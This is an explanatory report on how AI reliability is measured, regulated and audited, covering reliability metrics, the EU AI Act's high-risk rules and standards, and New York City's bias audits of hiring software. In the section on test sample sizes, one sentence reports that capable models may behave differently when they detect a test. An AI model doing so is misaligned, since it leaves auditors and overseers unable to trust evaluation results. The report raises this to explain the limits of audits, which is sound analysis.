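# Regulating and auditing AI systems for reliability: the main regimes and the dispute over how to design them

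## What AI reliability means and how a rule can demand it

Governments regulate AI reliability through laws, standards and checks meant to ensure that AI systems work dependably in use. These are new and uneven across jurisdictions and industries. The European Union makes suppliers of high-risk systems show that they meet the law before they sell. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits of the largest AI developers, and medical AI and driverless cars have their own regimes. Courts can also award damages after a system has hurt someone. Legislators and scholars disagree about whether a rule should specify a method, a result, or a company's own process for managing risk.

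In this debate, reliability means how dependably a system performs as intended across repeated runs, changed conditions and real use, as distinct from its peak performance.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) ties any claim that a system is reliable or unreliable to a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. For example, a hospital might use a tool to sort referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine. The failure that matters most is putting an urgent letter in the routine pile. The conditions might be typed letters about adult patients from the practices in one district. The evidence would be a record of how the tool sorted letters that specialists had already classified. The paper also counts it as a success when a system lacks grounds for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. A letter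 that the tool hands to a nurse as unclear is therefore not a failure, though a tool that handed over every letter would be pointless.

### Four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four dimensions of reliability, based on what engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control mean by a reliable system. It then develops twelve metrics to measure them in AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The dimensions apply equally well to the referral tool.

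Consistency is whether a system gives the same result when a task is repeated under identical conditions. A tool that sorts letters, for example, should put the same letter in the same pile on Monday and on Tuesday. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, took the share p of successes, and scored the task (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures dependability separately from skill. Staff can at least plan around a tool that always fails on the same letters.

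Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. For example, a robust system should recognise an urgent letter whether the doctor writes "haemoptysis" or "coughing up blood". The metric is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances were simulated tool failures, changed data formats, and five rewordings of each instruction.

Predictability is how well a system's stated confidence tracks its success, and it has two parts. Calibration means that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If a tool reports 90% confidence on every letter it sorts and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a nurse choose which letters to reread.

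Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how bad a system's failures are. Sending a patient with a sore knee to the urgent clinic wastes an appointment, while leaving a patient with a suspected tumour in the routine pile may be fatal. They calculate a safety score by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracting the product from 1. They keep this score out of the overall reliability average because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still look fine on average.

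### Why a more capable model need not be more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steeply but overall reliability rose only a little, which complicates regulation. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The proposed explanation is that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run.

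The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with a single software set-up. One was cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. Today's leading models are newer than any in the sample. The direction of the finding is more trustworthy than its size.

Measuring reliability separately from capability is redundant only for a system that succeeds every time, since such a system is consistent by definition. Two systems can each succeed on 90% of tasks while one fails on the same known tenth and the other fails on a different tenth every day. A hospital can route the tasks the first system fails on to its staff, but it can do very little about the second system's failures.

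More recent figures show that a highly capable model can still be unreliable on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of hard factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published in November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The same model ranked second among all models on the firm's overall index of capability, and second for factual accuracy.

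Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it did not get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Argon answered about 48% of all questions correctly, so out of 100 questions it got roughly 48 right and 2 wrong and declined 50. A model with the same accuracy and Astra's guessing rate would get about 31 wrong. Astra itself makes fewer errors than that because its accuracy is higher. Google's stronger Carbon model scored 9 points above Argon on the overall index and had a guessing rate of 11%.

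A model can still become more reliable without becoming less capable. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for the preceding OpenAI model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The test also covers only part of one dimension of reliability, predictability. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version puts 3,000 questions to each model once, so the results don't measure consistency. The figures do show that a regulator cannot infer reliability from a capability ranking, so a rule has to give someone a reason to measure it separately.

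### Four ways to write the requirement

A health ministry that wants the referral tool to be reliable has roughly four options. Three work before harm occurs (*ex ante*) and one works after it (*ex post*).

With a prescriptive rule, the ministry specifies the method, design or test. It might require the vendor to test the tool on 5,000 past letters, each labelled by two specialists, and to send any letter that mentions one of forty listed symptoms straight to a nurse. An inspector can verify this from the vendor's files. But if the list of symptoms is poor, a fully compliant tool can still miss patients.

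An outcome-based rule, sometimes called performance-based, sets the required result and lets the company choose the method. The ministry might require that the tool put no more than one in 1,000 urgent letters in the routine pile. The vendor could then use any model. But someone must count the misses, which requires specialists to reread letters the tool has marked as routine. Otherwise, the hospital learns of a miss only when a patient gets worse.

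Under a management-based rule, the hospital has to plan, document and follow its own process for controlling the risk. It would list the ways sorting can go wrong, choose its own limit on misses, name a responsible doctor, keep logs, and review them every quarter. The inspector checks that the plan exists and that staff follow it, so two hospitals with quite different limits could both comply.

The ministry could also write no rule and rely on liability. A patient whose letter sat in the routine pile for four months could sue, and a court would decide whether the hospital or the vendor pays. The prospect of paying is supposed to make both careful beforehand, though how well that works is a question for economics.

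Actual statutes mix these freely, and liability usually backs up whichever of the others a legislature has chosen. Any single requirement covers only a small part of reliability. A tool could stay within the limit of one miss in 1,000 and still sort the same borderline letter differently from one day to the next. The limit covers only misses, so if the ministry cares about consistency, it has to require that separately.

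### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI rules. An evaluation tests what a system does. For example, an evaluator might run the referral tool on 3,000 old letters and count the misses, and the result would be a number.

An audit is a structured check of a system or a company against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. The auditor may use that number as evidence and may also read logs, interview staff and inspect procedures. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) argues that an audit of an algorithm should cover the technical test, organisational processes and the system's effect on the people around it. In the hospital, the auditor would check whether nurses still glance through the routine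 pile now that software fills it.

Conformity assessment is the procedure a maker uses to show, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. It can include evaluations and audits. Certification means issuing a written statement that a product, process or company meets a given standard. Buyers tend to rely on the certificate without seeing the evidence behind it, which saves them from having to check it themselves but puts them at risk if the evidence is weak.

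Any of these checks can be first-party, in which the company examines itself, or third-party, in which an auditor independent of the company examines it. Groves uses a separate term, second-party audit, for work that a company commissions from an outside firm, and notes that there is no consensus on what makes an auditor independent. Legislation often defines independence more loosely. New York City's hiring law, for example, calls an audit independent even though the employer commissions it. In this common usage, an auditor can count as a third party even when the company it examines pays for the audit.

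### What an audit can establish

An audit can settle some questions outright. If an auditor gives the tool an urgent letter twice and the tool files it as routine both times, the tool can make that mistake, however well it handles other letters. An audit can also show whether the hospital kept the logs it promised to keep.

Showing that a failure is absent, or rare enough, is much harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for drawing that conclusion from a test. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from luck, the test inputs must resemble those in real use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the particular test items. An auditor who tests the referral tool on 200 tidy letters from a teaching hospital, some of which the vendor used in training, meets none of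 these conditions but may still write a favourable report.

The result would be false assurance, in which an audit or certificate gives people confidence that the evidence does not support. This can happen without dishonesty, as when an auditor correctly finds that the hospital followed its own risk plan and newspapers report that the tool is safe. Limited access can also cause it. Groves found that auditors of hiring software struggled to get the data they needed, and an auditor who sees only what the company hands over can describe the documents accurately but still be wrong about the system. Even when an audit is sound, developers do not always fix or withdraw a system that the auditor found inadequate.

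### How much a clean record proves

The sample-size problem has an exact answer. Suppose the tool misses each urgent letter with unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets one letter right is then 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose it has done exactly that. Which values of p does this clean record make implausible? The usual convention is to reject any value under which so good a result would turn up less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the p that solves

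(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the formal treatment.

With n = 100 the bound is 3/100, or 3% (the exact equation gives 2.95%). A tool that handles a hundred urgent letters without a miss could therefore still miss almost three in every hundred. With n = 3,000 the bound is 0.1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the exact thresholds: 29 trials without a failure to put the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold requires about ten times as many trials.

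For the ministry's outcome-based limit of one miss in 1,000, this means the tool must handle about 3,000 urgent letters without a miss. Routine letters don't count towards the total, so if one referral in ten is urgent, the specialists have to label about 30,000 letters to find enough urgent ones. A tool with a true miss rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail this test about 26% of the time. A regulator could allow one miss and keep the same bound, but would then need roughly 4,750 urgent letters.

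For very rare and very serious failures, counting errors requires an impractical amount of observation. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by counting alone would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

Kaur reaches the same limit by asking how much a clean test result should change an open-minded observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and the model then produces none on a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public set. The probability of the worse rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. If the choice is between one in 100 and one in 200, the same result cuts it to about 7%. Kaur reviewed eight test suites and accordingly found them adequate for common harms but orders of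 magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The mathematics seems to support this conclusion, so tests of ordinary size are worth having as long as nobody cites them for claims about one-in-a-million events.

All of these bounds rest on assumptions that can easily fail. One is that the trials are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, and referral letters have the same problem, since a practice may write all of its letters on one form. In the extreme case, where the tool handles every letter from a given practice equally well or badly, 3,000 letters from 30 practices amount to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

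The letters must also come from conditions like those in which the system will be used. Testing on summer letters gives little information about how the system will perform in a winter flu season, and testing on typed letters gives none about how it will handle scanned handwriting. Kaur raises a further difficulty with the most capable models, which may behave differently when they detect a test.

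Finally, the system must stay the same. Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. A hospital that receives ten urgent letters a day needs 300 days to collect 3,000. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in month eight, the hospital may have to start counting again.

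## The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, makes the seller of a risky AI system responsible for producing evidence that it works. Europe has long regulated lifts and toys in this way. The maker meets a list of legal requirements, compiles a file of evidence, puts a CE mark on the product and may then sell it throughout the Union. The heaviest duties, which apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, were due to start in August 2026. A few days beforehand, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

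This section uses the example of a firm that sells CV-screening software. The software ranks job applicants based on their applications, and a recruiter interviews those near the top. The Act calls the firm the provider and an employer that uses the software the deployer. Employers have some duties, such as assigning a competent person to oversee the software, but the provider must do most of the work.

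### From classification to incident reports

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the European product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It may also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, policing and border control. Point 4 of Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

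Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, adds that a system made of connected parts is assessed as a whole. A provider presumably couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by describing a connected CV reader and ranking module as two products.

Article 6 exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs to a common format. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance at work is profiling. So the CV-screening tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

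Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. Throughout the product's life, the provider must identify what could go wrong and test the tool against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance (Article 9). The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must check them for bias (Article 10). A firm can hardly tell whether its tool rejects applicants of one ethnic origin too often without knowing their origins, but data-protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act lets providers use it where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and requires them to delete it afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers.

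The provider must also write a technical file describing how the tool works, what data went into it and how it performed in tests (Article 11 and Annex IV). The tool must log events automatically (Article 12) and come with instructions for the employer that state its expected accuracy (Article 13). A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, disregard a ranking and stop the tool (Article 14). Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the closest the Act comes to requiring reliability directly.

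Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, product changes and incident reports, with named people accountable for them. This is the most clearly management-based part of the Act. An inspector can check the system without judging how well the tool ranks people.

The firm then completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (in digital form for software) and registers the tool in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment if the tool is substantially modified. For systems that continue learning after sale, changes that the firm planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. The reassessment rule is meant to keep evidence from going out of date when a vendor replaces the underlying model, though its effect will depend largely on what authorities treat as "substantial".

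Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the tool performs after it is sold. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for that plan, but the Omnibus removed its power to do so and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discovery that the tool had been marking down older applicants could qualify even if nobody was physically harmed. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

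### What "appropriate" accuracy means

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It doesn't specify metrics or numerical thresholds, so the provider chooses both and declares them in the instructions for use.

The choice of metric can change which tool looks better. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be right about 950 of them, so its seller could truthfully report an accuracy of 95%. A second tool finds 40 of the 50 suitable applicants but also puts forward 60 unsuitable ones. It makes 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93%, but it finds 80% of the suitable applicants while the first tool finds none.

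The second firm could raise its 80% by putting more applicants forward, but recruiters would then have more to read. Article 15 does not settle how many good applicants a tool may miss to save a recruiter a day's reading, and that question is partly a moral one.

Article 15 is in effect an outcome-based rule that doesn't specify the required outcome. Legislators left it vague because it covers exam marking, credit scoring and the control of power grids, and no single threshold could suit them all. Article 8 gives some guidance by tying compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

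Article 15 also covers the dimensions of reliability only in part. It covers robustness by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, so a tool that reads single-column CVs well but garbles two-column ones would struggle to comply. It covers consistency in one sense, because overall accuracy has to hold up over time, though arguably the ranking of an individual CV need not stay the same. It does not cover predictability, since it sets no requirements for the tool's confidence scores.

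### How standards supply the detail

Since 1985, European product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, and the AI Act does the same. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard after reviewing it, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. In its 2025 request to the two organisations, the Commission explained that this presumption applies only to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

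Standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow one must describe in its technical file how it met the requirement instead, and must persuade an inspector to accept its reading of "appropriate". Most firms will probably prefer the standard. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an annex matches each clause to an article of the law. The standard can therefore turn a goal in the law into a list of what the firm's engineers must measure, on which kinds of data, and in what form they must report it. So although the law is written in terms of outcomes, it is largely prescriptive in practice for a firm that follows the standard.

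In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it uses to review standards. A standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A clause requiring the CV firm to "select suitable metrics" would do badly on that checklist.

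Even so, a standard is unlikely to specify what share of suitable applicants a screening tool must find, because JTC 21 is writing its main standards for all sectors. It will more likely specify how providers must choose, measure and report accuracy, and let them set the required level. Employers could then compare two vendors' figures on the same basis, which they can't do now, but neither figure would be a legal minimum.

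### Who does the checking

For most uses in Annex III, a high-risk system does not need a certificate from a notified body before sale. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) sets the assessment procedure for each kind of system.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Notified body needed? |
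|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider's choice of Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
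| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A | The procedure in that product's own law | Depends on that law |

The CV-screening firm belongs in the first row. Under Annex VI, it must verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, examine its technical file against the requirements, and check that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It doesn't have to show any of this to anyone outside the firm before the tool goes on sale. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the management system and the file. It can also run its own tests and, where necessary, get access to the trained model.

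Under the rules in the table, a maker of facial-recognition software has to go to a notified body when standards are missing. In the same situation, a maker of hiring software still assesses itself, even though it has less to assess itself against.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. It has not done so, and the recitals to the Omnibus confirm that biometric systems are the only Annex III uses in which notified bodies now have a role. For products, the recitals add that a maker who may choose a procedure based on harmonised standards under its own safety law keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with a code of practice that provides for some outside evaluation.)

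Public market surveillance authorities provide the independent check on hiring software, after it goes on sale. They can demand the technical file and the data, order corrections and take a product off the market. Which authority is in charge depends partly on who built the underlying model. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A national authority supervises a firm that sells CV-screening software and licenses its language model from an unrelated company.

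### The standards in late 2026

One harmonised standard for high-risk systems has taken legal effect so far. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The CV firm can therefore get a presumption that its procedures comply, but it can't yet get one for the accuracy of its rankings.

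The rest are drafts. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and the public comment. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage that month, over eight months behind schedule, and is listed for publication in January 2027. The standard that covers logging, *prEN 18229-1*, reached enquiry more than fifteen months late and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. A second part of that series covers accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards portal, lists only two full European standards among the committee's major published documents, one on quality management and one on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

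EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a logging standard published on schedule would take effect around the end of August 2027, only three months before the duties for hiring software begin.

Several things slowed work on the standards. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. Using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could have saved time, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because it rests on a different idea of risk. ISO management standards deal mainly with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with the people a system affects. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted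 together.

CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft that passes its enquiry may skip the formal vote. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves months, but even a good objection to a draft may not change the first version to take legal effect.

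### The case for and against the delay

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems, including hiring software, were due to apply. It postponed those duties by sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products under Annex I by a year to 2 August 2028. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

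Legislators gave two main reasons in the recitals: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the system. Both delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, though estimates of what the Act costs vary widely. The argument has force because, on the original date, the CV firm would have had to declare its tool appropriately accurate with no cited standard to define the term and, in some countries, no working authority to ask. Two firms could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith. Even EN 18286, the first standard to be ready, took legal effect only in October.

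There are good arguments on the other side. Providers of hiring software assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists, so Article 43 did not make the duties impossible to perform. Providers can keep logs, write a technical file and tell employers about error rates without an agreed definition of "appropriate". The Commission could also have written its own common specifications, which Article 41 allows when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use that power, though it might issue guidance. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law still protect job applicants in the meantime, but neither requires the file of test evidence that would help a rejected applicant show what went wrong.

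The delay also means that more systems will be exempt after the duties begin. Under Article 111, systems already on the market at that point are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale indefinitely without a conformity assessment, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Software changes often, so many tools will lose the exemption within a year or two. But the rule gives firms a reason to keep selling an old model when a better one would trigger the full set of duties. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, but a much weaker reason to exempt products that reach the market in the meantime.

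Besides changing dates, the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized firms, including many sellers of hiring software, use a simplified quality management system that was previously open only to the very smallest firms. It also lets notified bodies that already assess products under other safety laws assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products start, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act itself.

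### Value judgements in a technical committee

If standards define what "appropriate" means, the people who write them decide some of the moral questions that the legislators left open. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A committee of engineers can say how to measure the share of suitable applicants that a tool misses, but whether it may miss more women than men, and by how much, is a moral question that a standard on bias or accuracy can hardly avoid.

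Critics also say the committee is unrepresentative. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that of 143 members of JTC 21, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission responded by citing an internal committee questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

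Both figures could be right. A questionnaire covers only the people who answer it, and some "independents" may be people whom the campaigners classed as consultants. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics.

In its defence, the Commission argues that writing testable specifications takes industry knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses sit on the committee with EU funding, and that the small-business group chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. ANEC, the consumer group, confirms in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The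 Commission's main argument is that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited it, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

The review is a safeguard, as the case of ISO/IEC 42001 shows, but it is better suited to catching a standard that falls short of the law than to settling a choice the law leaves open. If one draft allowed a tool to miss a fifth of suitable applicants and another a tenth, both might count as "appropriate", and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked earlier about leaving fundamental rights to private bodies, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that adding such rights to product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". Returning the choice to providers would not make it more public, because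 each would set its own limit.

Secrecy makes all this harder to judge. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished ones. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court didn't rule on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission says that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

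Anjinho closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She also made non-binding suggestions for how the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open about their procedures.

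## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias by an outside auditor, using a statistic the law specifies. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The EU has taken almost the opposite approach. When its duties for hiring software begin in December 2027, a firm that sells a CV-screening tool will assess its own tool and choose how to measure accuracy.

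### What employers must do

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces it, later adopted rules. They apply to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, a simplified result such as a score or ranking. The law covers this software only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgement.

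If a shop chain decides whom to interview by giving a tool's score 40% of the weight, work experience 35% and a written answer 25%, the law covers the tool. If the chain instead gives the score 35% and work experience 40%, and never lets the score overrule anything else, the law no longer covers the tool, even though the software and the applicants are the same.

A covered tool needs a bias audit every year. Perkins Coie, a law firm, explains that the auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and no significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer still hires the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the employer. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

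DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says applicants have a right to "opt out" of the tool by requesting another selection process. In Wright and colleagues' narrower reading, applicants may ask for an alternative, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year could cost at most $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so total fines are hard to estimate.

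### How the impact ratio works

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each group. This is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 applicants in one group and 90 of 300 in another. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the second group's impact ratio is

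30% ÷ 40% = 0.75.

The auditor repeats this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability.

Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The tool in the example, with a ratio of 0.75, would have needed to select six more people from the second group to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer can post the ratio on its website and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit.

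The ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool chooses employees or whether its results are consistent. If a lottery replaced the tool and picked 290 of the 800 applicants, everyone would have the same 36% chance. On average, it would pick about 181 people from the first group and 109 from the second, giving a ratio of 1. With groups this large, the ratio would stay above 0.82 about 95% of the time, so the lottery would nearly always satisfy the four-fifths rule. Yet a second draw the next day would give almost half of the applicants a different result.

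New York City's rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found auditors who had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could hardly show how the tool treats real people.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is bad, either. A test for a required licence may select fewer people from one group because fewer of them hold the licence. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Answering that would take evidence that Local Law 144 doesn't require, such as a comparison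 of the scores with how well the people hired went on to do their jobs.

### Ways to get a misleading ratio

Even as a measure of bias, the ratio can mislead. When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers can rarely interview half of their applicants. In the example, 250 of the 500 and 150 of the 300 might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 80, and 62 of them come from the first group and 18 from the second, the interview rates are 12.4% and 6%, a ratio of about 0.48. The employer doesn't have to publish that second ratio.

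Missing data can matter even more. Many applicants don't disclose their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation, although they must report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group at a time. If 100 more people applied in the example without giving their race, and all of them belonged to the second group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 90 in 400, if none of them were selected, to 190 in 400, if all of them were. The ratio of that rate to the first group's 40% could therefore range from 0.56 to 1.19.

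They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, the true values of 70% of the ratios they could test might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a published audit.

Employers who share a vendor may also pool their data. This gives the auditor a larger sample, but the result is an average across companies that may use quite different cut-offs. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

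### What researchers could find

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job applicant's perspective. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the research team counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

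The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Neither limitation would explain missing audit reports, which employers must post publicly.

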